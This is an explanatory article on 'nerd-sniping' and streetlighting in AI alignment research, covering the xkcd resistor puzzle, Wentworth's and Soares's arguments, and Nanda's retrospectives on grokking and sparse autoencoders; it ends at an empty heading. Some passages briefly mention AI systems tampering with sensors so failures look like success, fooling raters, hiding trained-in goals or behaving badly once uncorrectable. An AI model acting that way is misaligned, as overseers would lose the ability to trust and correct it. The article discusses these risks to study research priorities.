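# Interesting versus important problems: nerd-sniping in alignment research

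## What nerd-sniping is

Nerd-sniping means distracting someone with a puzzle so absorbing that they drop what they were doing. The term comes from a December 2007 strip of *xkcd*, Randall Munroe's webcomic about science and mathematics. AI alignment researchers have borrowed it for the mistake of taking up a problem because it is elegant or solvable, and staying with it even though little depends on the answer. Some think their whole field drifts toward such problems, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the word to warn his colleagues. The evidence for such a drift is mostly argument, researchers' judgments of their own past work, and case studies, with very little measurement.

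### The comic and its puzzle

The strip, number 356, takes place beside a pedestrian crossing. Explain xkcd's *Nerd Sniping*, a fan-run wiki page, has a full transcript. Black Hat, a recurring character who enjoys other people's misfortunes, sits in a chair by the kerb and tells a bystander that a certain type of brain is "easily disabled", because it involuntarily drops everything else when shown an interesting problem. When a physicist is halfway across the road, Black Hat shouts and lifts a sign showing part of an infinite grid of ideal one-ohm resistors. The sign asks for the equivalent resistance between two marked nodes. The physicist stops to consider possible approaches, and a truck drives through the place where he is standing. The bystander wants no part in this, but Black Hat encourages him to make his own sign, explaining that physicists are worth two points and mathematicians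 three.

Munroe had been nerd-sniped by the puzzle himself. He found it in the Google Labs Aptitude Test, a parody of a school exam, and he and a professor filled a blackboard without making progress. According to Explain xkcd, he was irritated to learn later that it was a physics research problem, far harder than the questions around it. The wiki's editors suggest such a question could be useful in a real exam, because a candidate who cannot leave it alone would never reach the easier ones.

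The same page includes a true story that may have inspired the strip. The mathematician John Conway left a lecture in Cambridge thinking about a problem that the geometer Donald Coxeter had just posed. When the solution came to him in the middle of a road, he stopped, and a large truck hit him. Conway limped back, bruised, and told Coxeter the answer. It became a joint paper, and Conway called the theorem "the murder weapon".

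Part of the puzzle's appeal is that a simpler version can be solved almost immediately. The equivalent resistance between two points is the resistance of the single resistor that could replace the whole grid between them. If one amp enters the grid at one point and leaves at the other, the voltage between them in volts equals the equivalent resistance in ohms, because Ohm's law defines resistance as voltage divided by current.

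Take two neighbouring nodes, A and B.

1. Put one amp in at A and let it spread outward through the grid. Four identical resistors leave A, so by symmetry each carries a quarter of an amp, including the one that leads to B.
2. Now take one amp out at B instead, and let it arrive from far away. By the same symmetry a quarter of an amp reaches B through each of its four resistors, including the one from A.
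3. Add the two flows together. One amp now enters at A and leaves at B, and the resistor between them carries ¼ + ¼ = ½ amp. Half an amp through one ohm makes half a volt, so the equivalent resistance is ½ ohm.

The answer is right, but the argument has a gap, which MathPages' *Infinite Grid of Resistors* explains in detail. Step 1 sends an amp into the grid without accounting for where it goes. The number of resistors leading outward from A grows ring by ring as 4, 12, 20, 28 and so on, so the resistance from A to the far distance is roughly 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/20 + 1/28 + …, a sum that grows without limit. No finite voltage could push the amp that far. A careful solver has to start with a large finite grid, let it grow, and show that the two flows cancel at the edge. On a truly infinite grid, the question has no single answer until someone specifies how the voltages and currents behave far away.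 Anyone who enjoyed the three steps now has a second, subtler problem to think about, and still hasn't started on the one on the sign.

The two nodes on the sign are a knight's move apart, two steps one way and one step across. No single resistor joins them, and symmetry determines only the currents right beside the point where the amp goes in. The school rules for resistors in series and in parallel do not help either, because no two resistors in the grid are in series or in parallel. *The Problem in the “Nerd Sniping” xkcd Comic*, an online walk-through, replaces the voltages with the question of how many more times someone wandering the grid at random will visit one node than another. It then applies Fourier analysis and uses a computer to evaluate the last integral. The resistance is 4/π − ½, or about 0.773 ohms.

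In 2014, a reader of Explain xkcd noticed that the discussion under the comic's page had turned from the comic to the circuit in the first comment. Visitors were still posting their own solutions years later.

In the strip, somebody holds up the sign on purpose. Researchers use the word more loosely, usually for cases where no one is to blame and a person comes across an absorbing question during ordinary work and follows it. There is nothing wrong with the resistor problem or the physicist's interest in it, except that it distracts him while he is crossing a road.

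### Alignment research and some of its terms

Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend them to pursue, including when the systems become too capable for people to check everything they do. The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems. They train a neural network by automatically adjusting a very large collection of numbers over many rounds until its outputs score well, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. A good score shows that the system behaves well in the situations the developers tried, but not what it would do elsewhere, for instance where it would benefit from behaving badly and nobody could correct it. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses only the technical side of the problem but says the other sides are crucially important too.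 Arguments about nerd-sniping mostly concern the technical side, because that is where the puzzles are.

One branch of this work, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. Researchers can read every number inside a network they have access to, but the numbers alone don't explain what the network is doing. So they look for parts they think carry out a recognisable step, then alter a part and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. If they could do this thoroughly, they might catch a system that behaves well for bad reasons, which behavioural tests alone could miss.

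Large networks are very hard to take apart in this way, so researchers often begin with a toy model, which is a small, artificial network or setting that is simple enough to understand. A finding from a toy model may depend on the simplification. The resistor grid is itself a toy version of a circuit. According to MathPages, the question has no definite answer if the grid is strictly infinite and its resistors strictly ideal, and solvers get one only by tacitly assuming that the grid behaves like a very large real one. Applying a result from a toy network to a large one takes the same kind of assumption, with less to support it.

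Researchers usually defend such a project with a theory of change, the chain of steps by which the research is supposed to lead to a better outcome. In an interpretability project, for example, a team might first learn to recognise, from a small model's internal activity, when the model is deceiving its user. The method would then work on much larger models, and a company would run it before releasing a product and hold back a model that fails. The project helps as intended only if every step happens, and the team may control only the first.

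### Interesting, tractable and important

Interesting, tractable and important problems are different things, though people often conflate them. A problem is interesting if it is satisfying to work on, whatever follows from the answer. It is tractable if people can make progress on it with the methods and time available. It is important if its answer would change a decision or remove an obstacle to AI going well. Interest depends on the person and tractability on the available tools, so both can change while the problem's importance stays the same.

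Suppose a researcher has three months for a project. She could work out exactly how a tiny network sorts short lists of numbers. This is interesting and probably tractable, but it won't change what anyone does unless the finding carries over to larger systems. She could instead read several hundred logs of an AI system at work to see how much misbehaviour an automated monitor is missing. This is tedious but well within her reach, and a company could use the result to decide whether to trust the monitor. She might also be drawn to the question of whether a system that passes every test would still behave well once nobody could correct it. That question is one of the most important in the field, but she couldn't settle it in three months with present methods.

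The best-known advice on choosing problems requires a feasible approach, so being solvable doesn't count against a problem. Richard Hamming (1986), who had retired from Bell Labs, gave the talk *You and Your Research* on why so few scientists make significant contributions. He said that physicists at Bell Labs had never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success at any of these would have brought a Nobel Prize and as much money as they wanted. "They are not important problems because we do not have an attack," he said. By an attack he meant a reasonable way to begin.

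Hamming's "important" covers what the definitions above separate into "important" and "tractable". He therefore calls antigravity unimportant, whereas under those definitions it is important but hopeless. Both usages lead to much the same advice, that a large potential benefit doesn't justify spending years on a problem nobody knows how to start. It also follows that a researcher can reasonably pick the more solvable of two equally important questions, though it would be a mistake to treat solvability as a reason to want the answer.

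His rule fits alignment less well than physics. A physicist can safely ignore antigravity, because no one is about to build a machine whose safety depends on it. Alignment researchers expect companies to keep building more capable systems whether or not anyone has found an attack on the hard questions. Ignoring those questions could therefore do harm, and finding an attack becomes part of the job. A toy model can be a sensible place to look for one. This makes nerd-sniping hard to spot from outside, because two people may run the same experiment on the same small network, one as a first step towards a method for large systems and the other because the network is fun to take apart. They differ in whether a believable theory of change connects the experiment to anything else, and in whether they would stop if that connection broke.

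The philosopher Amanda Askell described the problem as an academic habit. She now leads the team at the AI company Anthropic that shapes the character of its chatbot, Claude, and in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* she told Valentine (2026) that she does this work for "the possibility that it makes AI go well". In 2018 she had just finished a doctorate on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes if the world contains infinitely many people. In *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, she said that academics tend to pursue whatever is interesting as a puzzle, and treat it as a bonus if the puzzle also seems important. She thought they should care less about whether a problem is interesting. Others credit her with calling the hazard "intelligence traps" and the puzzles "glorified crossword puzzles". The first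 name suits the comic, in which the physicist is drawn in because he has the training to take the puzzle seriously.

Askell also separated importance from urgency, using her own thesis as an example. Some of the most plausible principles in ethics contradict one another in an infinite world, and she thought this mattered for ethics as a whole. But she saw no need to settle it soon, and so no reason for people to spend all their time on it. She doubted she would choose the same topics again. At the time of the interview she was moving into the ethics and policy of AI, where she saw many questions that were "tractable and important and interesting". She objected that academics first ask whether a question is interesting and consider its importance only as an afterthought.

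### Why the choice is hard to check

Anyone can test the answer to the resistor puzzle. Two different derivations give the same figure, and a doubter could solder together a large finite grid and measure the resistance. Alignment researchers can test their findings too. Other teams can repeat an experiment, and researchers can check a claim about what part of a network does by altering that part. But these tests concern whether a finding is true. Whether it was worth having depends on the later steps in its theory of change. For much of the field, those steps involve systems that do not yet exist, which would be capable enough to get past human oversight and whose misbehaviour could do irreversible damage.

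A project can therefore meet its own goals without anyone learning whether it helped. The deception detector described earlier might work perfectly on every model its makers try, and other groups might confirm the result, but it could still fail on the first system where it was needed. If that system turned out to be harmless anyway, no one might ever discover the failure. Today's models give partial feedback, since they misbehave too and a method that cannot catch them is unlikely to do better later. A success on today's models is weaker evidence than a failure, because a more capable system may differ in the respect that made the method work.

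Even someone wary of puzzles can find it hard to say which ones matter. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Wiblin asked Askell about "cluelessness", the problem of how to choose well when one cannot predict the long-run effects of one's actions. She first grouped it with infinite ethics, as important but not necessarily urgent. A few sentences later she partly took that back, because a neat solution to the abstract problem might give the practical work a much better foundation. She did not claim to know which view was right. An alignment researcher who wonders whether a toy model will ever apply to a real system is usually in the same position, and has to decide how to spend the next year before there is evidence either way.

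## Why researchers drift toward easier problems

Alignment researchers can usually tell within a few months whether a project is producing results, but often not whether it will ever help with alignment. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), a post on the online forum LessWrong, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this difference can lead a whole field toward easy problems. He calls the outcome streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

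Wentworth believes the large majority of AI safety researchers are now streetlighting. He takes this as given and refers doubters to other posts, including one by Nate Soares. His post therefore explains how such a drift could happen but offers little evidence that it has.

### Selection for visible progress

His main example has two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, each with a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice is excited about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows, including things its users can't check. Bob is excited about debate, in which two AI systems argue before a judge in the hope that the truth will be easier to defend. After a few months Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on governance. Bob has some results from toy settings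 and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any likely bottleneck, but that is much harder to measure than Bob's output.

Each of them chose a problem out of interest, not because it was easy. Selection came later, based on who had enough results to stay on. Some invented numbers show how strong this selection can be. Suppose a hundred newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year a fifth of those on hard problems and four fifths of those on easy ones have enough results to stay on. After two years, 2 people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, even if every funder wants the hard problems solved.

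Selection differs from nerd-sniping, which requires a puzzle that someone finds hard to put down. Selection could fill the field with people working on easy problems even if none of them liked puzzles. The two can also work together, as when a researcher is absorbed in a toy problem and can keep working on it because it yields a paper every six months. Wentworth concedes that selection would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones.

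One reader of the post had recently stopped what he called the "paper grind" and would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Another wanted funding that would let some newcomers explore for a year or two without a six-month deadline. A third pointed out that people rarely write up their failures. The next newcomer can therefore imitate and extend Bob's toy results but has nothing to read from Alice's months of work. Introductory courses may reinforce the pattern. One commenter complained that BlueDot, which runs a popular course on AI safety, had dropped its module on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealised agent. Three fifths of the articles in BlueDot's short introduction to why alignment is difficult were about training models on feedback from people or other models.

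Companies select theories as well as people. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy. One adviser thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while another holds a view that might permit racing if interpreted loosely. The executive adopts the second view, and the version that spreads through the company is more favorable to racing than the adviser's own. A later reviewer who disliked most of Wentworth's post agreed with this part, calling the incentives at AI companies to think alignment is easy "certainly real".

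### Flinching and recruitment

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains all of the drift, because newcomers seem to turn away from hard problems before anyone has had time to reward or punish them. His example is Carol, who is also studying how to elicit a model's knowledge. She notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors its developers rely on. A disaster would then look like a success, and the developers would have no error signal to correct the system with. She wonders briefly whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, sees nowhere to begin, flinches, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the easier version is useful partial progress, or that her work will help with near-term systems and those systems will solve the rest. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about a justification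 at all, because the people around her treat the work as useful.

This part of the argument is difficult to test. Wentworth says that a person who is flinching will always find another rationalisation if someone argues her out of the first. But a researcher with good reasons for starting with an easier version would give the same explanations as Carol, and Wentworth doesn't say how to tell them apart. One commenter asked whether the flinch really happens, since in his experience people win respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another was sure it does, and recalled that five years earlier researchers had said almost openly that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends. A third, who teaches problem-solving and sometimes puts students in Carol's position on purpose, had noticed that they went quiet when they got stuck, and he thought that was when they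 were really thinking.

The post is weakest on recruitment. Wentworth blames a pipeline that starts in student clubs of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He thinks it brings in fairly typical science undergraduates, whereas starting to make progress on the core problems takes roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. A commenter familiar with admissions to MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, replied that only about 20 percent of participants in its last four or so rounds had been undergraduates, that about half had been working professionals, and that student groups ranked sixth among sources of applicants. These figures cover only one programme, but Wentworth names it in his story about Alice and Bob. They don't undermine the selection argument, because experienced physicists on six-month grants would face the same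 pressure.

### Soares's hard bits

The claim that researchers avoid the hard problems depends on which problems are hard. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, gives his view in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to generalise far beyond the situations it was trained in, and that its alignment will generalise much less well. He calls this the sharp left turn, and usually compares it to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, and they acquired hunger and sexual desire because these helped them do so. Then culture let people accumulate knowledge much faster than their genes could change, and they invented birth control, which let them satisfy sexual desire without passing on their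 genes.

Soares asks whether each of about a dozen plans would help keep a system pointed at a chosen goal after that transition. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares compares this with a simpler task, building a system that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, but he thinks nobody knows how to keep a system pursuing it once the system's abilities grow rapidly. Truth is much harder to define, so a plan that starts with a reliably truthful system assumes a solution to the diamond problem and to the added difficulty of defining truth.

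He makes a similar complaint about a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge, in which developers train a second system alongside the first to report what the first one knows. The second system might do well for years and then fail when the first develops concepts unlike any it had before, which is when people would most need the second to work. If the second system did keep up, it would itself be very capable, and its developers would have to keep it honest too.

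A research programme can pass the test without having a good chance of success. Soares approves of Wentworth's own programme, which looks for concepts that any intelligent system would form because they reflect objective facts about the world. If such concepts exist, people might be able to find them even in a very alien mind. Soares doubts that they exist in the form the programme needs, but says that success would solve a big part of the problem. In the dialogue he writes, however, an imaginary Wentworth admits to working mostly on something else. Soares distinguishes Wentworth's programme from plans that try to get around the difficulty, for example by splitting AI into many narrow services, none of which is dangerous alone. He is glad that some people pursue these contingency plans, but he objects to a field that consists almost entirely of them.

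His advice on choosing problems therefore applies more to the field than to any one person. He says that solving his central problem is necessary but not sufficient, that there is "dignity in attacking a variety of other real problems", and that someone who makes a poor attempt deserves no more blame than someone who never tries. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated programmes, each of which would clearly solve the problem if it met its own goals, he would start to like the odds even while doubting every programme. He fears "death by problem not assailed". He thinks the problem is of normal difficulty and that very few people are working on it.

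The test depends on the prediction of a sharp left turn being right. Someone who expects abilities and alignment to improve together, a little with each round of training, will see no reason to mark a plan down for ignoring it. Soares says his view doesn't predict much more warning than researchers already have, so years of well-behaved models would do little to change his mind. He also acknowledges that most of the dialogues are with imaginary versions of his colleagues, few of whom saw them before publication, and he expects that he has misunderstood some of the plans.

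One of Wentworth's commenters objected to the whole approach because researchers disagree about what the hard part is. Theorists' lists of the core problems differ, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop both debate and the work on eliciting latent knowledge, once listed 27 disagreements with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. So most people's idea of the hard part must be at least partly wrong. A researcher who refuses to leave what they take to be the hard part may spend years on something irrelevant or hopeless, and the commenter guessed that such stubbornness had harmed the field as much as streetlighting.

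### Starting from a decision

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way to find important questions without first settling what the hard part is. Researchers would start with a decision, such as how to spend a large sum of money, and ask what the person making it would need to know. His first example is how difficult alignment is. If there were good arguments that it is very hard, funders could pay for a campaign to persuade governments and companies to slow down together. If there were good arguments that it is not, they could help the developers most likely to behave wisely get ahead. These policies conflict, so a better estimate of the difficulty would be very valuable.

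Karnofsky also asked which alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize, a sum meant only to convey the stakes. A suitable result might change many people's minds about how difficult alignment is, directly improve the odds of a good outcome, or make people's work more relevant as they aim for it. He thought funders would be glad to launch a well-designed prize, but warned that a bad one would draw researchers away from other work, as prizes are meant to do, and that it would be unfortunate to discover soon afterwards that a different prize would have been better.

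Most of the work would come before the announcement. Karnofsky would take each established line of research, imagine that it had gone as well as it could, and ask how confident he would feel about releasing a very capable system that depended on it. Then he would work backwards to the experimental results one should expect to see along the way. He would also try to invent an experiment whose outcome would move optimists and pessimists alike, starting with one that was sure to be inadequate:

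1. Train a language model to give answers that people rate as helpful, honest and harmless after a quick look.
2. Have other people spend much longer checking the answers.
3. If the careful raters are satisfied too, count this as some evidence that the model learned to be honest rather than to impress hurried judges.
4. Write down in detail what is wrong with the experiment, design another that meets the objection, and repeat.

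The obvious objection at step 4 is that a model capable enough to fool the careful raters would also pass, so the next version would need a way of knowing the right answer that doesn't depend on the raters. A researcher who repeats this loop several times may not win a prize, but will have a clearer idea of what evidence would count.

Several of these questions had fewer than ten people working on them, as far as Karnofsky knew. He described the normal practice in alignment as pushing forward one line of research and following one's intuitions about what is worth doing. He called that work enormously valuable and thought there might be good reasons for doing it this way. He wasn't sure that leading researchers should stop to compare whole agendas, and he pictured funders and less established researchers using the results. Such a comparison is also hard to start, because it requires understanding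 several agendas first, and it produces an argument instead of an experiment. By Wentworth's reasoning, projects like that lose their funding.

Karnofsky describes a kind of drift that Wentworth leaves out. Much research fits into existing academic and engineering traditions but isn't aimed at the hardest parts of the problem, and he suspected that a good deal of it served to make commercial products more impressive to the people evaluating them. Other work was done for the right reasons but was incomprehensible even to very intelligent outsiders. He wanted research that was relevant to the hardest parts and that a competent newcomer could join. He thought a "vanishingly small percentage" of current work qualified, though others he had talked to thought the share was very high.

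### Replies to Wentworth

The AI researcher Leo Gao accepted that most alignment work on present-day models is streetlighting, but he argued from the history of language models that this doesn't mean the field is failing. For years, many language specialists said that neural networks only matched surface patterns without grasping meaning, so making them bigger was not progress toward intelligence. Gao agreed that the networks were shallow but thought that scaling them was progress anyway. Researchers largely ignored the early papers on scaling, and when GPT-2 appeared in 2019, nobody could be sure whether its story about unicorns was a first step toward general intelligence or a passing amusement. Gao also said that at least 90 percent of the papers at a big machine-learning conference contribute nothing to general intelligence, yet the field still moves alarmingly fast.

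Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work is also what spreads. Gao answered that the most popular work on AI capabilities hadn't been the work that succeeded either. Wentworth also proposed asking whether a piece of research is general enough to remain relevant once people have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed unpredictably.

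The example of language models shows that a critic can't dismiss research just because it looks superficial. It is much less useful for predicting which superficial research will turn out well, because Gao chose it knowing how it ended. Language modellers also had an easy and fairly reliable way to measure progress, which was to test how well a network predicted text, and they could watch the results improve as the networks grew. Alignment researchers have no equivalent measure for the systems they worry about most.

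The two came closest to agreeing on interpretability. Gao thought it might turn out to work or might be a dead end, much like language models in 2019. Wentworth said he didn't usually count it among the work he was criticising. He thought about 90 percent of it was bad, often because of streetlighting, but that good work had a reasonable chance of spreading there. He said the field might plausibly be on course to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as the world seemed to have. Gao named four other promising areas, including deliberately creating misaligned models to study and finding ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. Wentworth called them basically useless for aligning systems much smarter than people, with a partial exception for one mathematical approach to how networks generalise.

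Another commenter objected that the story of Alice and Bob assumes Alice is right to give up and Bob is fooling himself, when the known theoretical objections to the two research programmes are far too weak to support that. A proof of impossibility could rule out a whole class of solutions, but nobody has one here, and people often declare that step-by-step improvement has failed when they have only stopped at the first obstacle. On this reading, Alice may have left too early, and Bob's toy results may be how work on a hard problem normally begins. A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* argued more generally that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". That is close to Hamming's rule that a problem isn't important until someone has an attack on it.

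Several readers directed the same charge at theorists who go straight for the hard problems. One said these theorists have no reliable sign that they are approaching anything useful, and may end up with "a bunch of cool math" that never connects to a real system. This is nerd-sniping in nearly its original form, and it threatens the people Wentworth most wants to recruit. Another reader called the theoretical work a castle in the clouds, because it sometimes assumes an agent with unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between the agent and the world. A defender replied that scientists in every technical field study what their models do at infinity, and that the theorists had worried about the missing boundary for years while practitioners ignored it. Both can be right, because an idealisation may be respectable and still hold researchers' attention long after they have stopped learning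 anything about real machines from it, as the infinite grid of resistors does.

### What a headcount could settle

Nobody in this argument has counted how many researchers work on easier problems. Soares gives an "overall impression" that most of the field, weighted by hours worked, is not trying to solve the problems he expects to be fatal. One of Wentworth's commenters had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and judged that the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. Each judges projects by his own view of what is hard, and Wentworth and Soares disagree even about eliciting latent knowledge. Wentworth treats it as the hard problem that Alice was honest enough to give up on. Soares thought the plan he had heard for solving it assumed away the hardest part.

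A careful census of what researchers work on would be more reliable than these impressions, but it wouldn't explain why they chose those topics. If it found that nine in ten work on problems with quick, visible results, the cause could be selection by funders, flinching from harder problems, commercial demand, a shared love of puzzles, or a sensible judgment that those are the problems people can solve. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask the researchers who left what they had been working on, and whether they stopped because they couldn't solve the problem or because their grant ran out.

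## Two cases from interpretability: grokking and sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda has twice said publicly whether a finished project was worth doing, which researchers rarely do. He first reviewed his own work on grokking, a network's delayed change from memorising its training examples to solving new ones. Later, he and his team at Google DeepMind reviewed their 2024 work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tools that rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. He comes closer to defending the grokking work and regretting the SAE work, even though the grokking work used a toy model and the team hoped SAEs would make large language models readable.

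### How a small network learned to add

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) studied the internals of a small network that had grokked addition modulo 113. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account five months later. In addition modulo 113, numbers start again at 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 50 + 80 is 130 − 113, or 17.

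There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind chatbots, on 30 percent of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

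Nanda had not predicted the method he found inside. The network treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation:

1. It converts each input, a and b, into the sine and cosine of an angle. The angle for a is wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Adding 113 to a number turns the angle through k full circles and so changes nothing, which is how the method takes care of the "modulo 113".
2. It combines the two angles using school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar formula for the sine.
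3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

For 50 + 80 and the answer 17, a + b − c is exactly 113, so all five cosines equal 1. No other answer makes them all peak together. The network gives the five waves somewhat different weights, but with equal weights three of the candidates would score as follows:

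| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

With only the first wave, the network could barely distinguish 25 from 17, because the unrounded score for 25 is 0.998. The other waves separate the two numbers.

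To check that the network works this way, the researchers deleted parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse, while keeping only those five cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70 percent.

They then looked for the same five frequencies in versions of the network saved earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method and relied on it more and more for the training pairs, although its results on unseen pairs hardly changed. From 9,400 to 14,000, it shed the memorised answers, because the training included weight decay, a steady pressure towards smaller numbers inside the network, and the rotation method needs smaller numbers than memorising does. The results on unseen pairs jumped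 only then, so the seemingly sudden improvement came from the last stage of a gradual process.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis took a lot of manual work, that their measures applied only to small networks on this one task, and that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### What Nanda thought of it afterwards

One reader of Nanda and Lieberum's post called it "some of the most significant alignment work" of recent years. Nanda replied that he "wouldn't personally consider this among the significant alignment work" and asked why the reader did.

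He was more positive about the paper around the end of 2023, when he wrote a self-review for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. He had been insecure about the paper for a while but was now very proud of it, and called it "one of the coolest pieces of research I've personally done". He thought its main achievement was to prove that people can recover a nontrivial, unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He also thought he had "semi-accidentally" picked a very good problem, because people outside interpretability already cared about grokking, a small network on a clean task was unusually easy to reverse-engineer, and doing so taught him something real about grokking.

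Much of the benefit went to the field and to his career. The paper was one of the first two or so on mechanistic interpretability at a leading machine-learning conference, and it had more than 100 citations within a year. He discounted a fair number of those because some authors just wanted a citation to show that the field existed. At least one researcher he mentored had entered interpretability because of the paper, and it was often what people knew him for. He wasn't certain that attracting people to interpretability was good for alignment, since he thought it plausible that the area already had too large a share of the effort, but on balance he was glad.

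He also thought people overrated the paper, especially the addition algorithm and the explanation of grokking. His techniques were so specific to modular addition that they were not much use on real models, though he hoped they might help explain how language models add. He thought grokking could also mislead people about how language models learn. It is fragile, appearing only when the settings are just right and the network sees the same data repeatedly. With slightly more or less data, the network generalises or memorises straight away. Something like "true reasoning" probably involves many mechanisms that develop at different times, so he didn't expect a model to grok it all at once. He thought people underestimated how much harder real models are, even a one-layer language model, and were too keen on taking apart more networks trained on small algorithmic tasks. He considered that work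 "largely played out" and doubted there was much value in showing again that it could be done.

That last point matters most for choosing problems. Before 2022, a sceptic could reasonably doubt that a trained network contained any algorithm a person could read. One rigorous example answered that doubt, and a second example using a different arithmetic problem would change far fewer minds. Later projects on toy problems therefore need another reason to be considered important, even though the puzzles are as absorbing as ever and the methods are now easier to copy.

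Some follow-ups did add to what was known about grokking. One group explained it as a competition between memorising and generalising mechanisms, and used the theory to predict new effects, which experiments confirmed. One prediction was that networks go back to memorising when trained further on less data. The literature review in *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) describes other papers on how much data grokking requires. It also describes a suggestion that transformers were responsible for grokking, which failed when researchers found it in other kinds of network. These are good scientific questions, but it's hard to name a decision about a large model that depends on the answers.

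Researchers also hoped to use such measures to warn that a model was about to gain a new ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. Researchers typically work out the measure from a fully trained network and then apply it to earlier versions of that network. This can explain how an ability developed but cannot give warning the first time the ability appears.

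### Better scores on sparse autoencoders

An SAE approximates a long list of numbers inside a language model as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features, many of which stand for something a person can name. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had a believable theory of change when it began working on SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that the team took them up because they might provide a readable version of any activity in a model, which would make many other things in interpretability far easier.

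For much of 2024 the team judged its SAEs by two scores, sparsity and reconstruction. Sparsity measures how few features an SAE uses at a time, which matters because a short list is easier for a person to understand. Reconstruction measures how much information the SAE loses, which researchers test by replacing the model's original activity with the SAE's version and checking how much the model's performance drops. The two scores trade off, because an SAE that uses more features can copy the original more closely. The team therefore counted better reconstruction at the same sparsity as progress.

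Suppose one SAE preserves 90 percent of a model's performance using 50 features at a time, and a new design preserves 93 percent (the figures are invented). The new design scores better, but the missing 7 percent could be noise or exactly what a safety researcher was looking for. The team could not say how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for any particular purpose. It found designs with better scores and showed that nothing broke when it used SAEs on the largest models, but it felt it had learned little about its original question in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential Anthropic paper on SAEs.

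The team learned far more when it tried to use SAEs for something. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget chosen knowledge. Another group had a more favourable result, in which SAEs seemed to help detect personal information, though they were still outperformed on English-only text. In 2025, Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert" to probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. He called them a "really boring technique" that works.

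SAEs did better when researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. Two researchers whom the team supervised were using SAEs to study why models make things up, and unexpectedly found features that were active when a model knew facts about a person or thing. Adjusting these features could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. In another project, researchers used SAEs to help find a goal that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Google DeepMind considers this great work but an imperfect test, because the researchers could search a dataset that included obviously suspicious training documents.

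The team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to collect examples of it. It cut back its SAE research because the benefits did not seem to justify the effort the field was putting in. This is the team's judgment of its own work, and we can't know how much faster the work would have gone in 2024 with different measures.

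The team admits to a bias towards "fancy" and intellectually satisfying techniques, so nerd-sniping may have been part of the problem. But a readable account of any model's activity would be important if someone could produce it. The bigger problem was a score that was easy to improve and only loosely connected to the question, which is closer to streetlighting. The grokking researchers had a stronger test, because deleting the five frequencies they claimed the network used could have proved them wrong.

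### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pair of prompts

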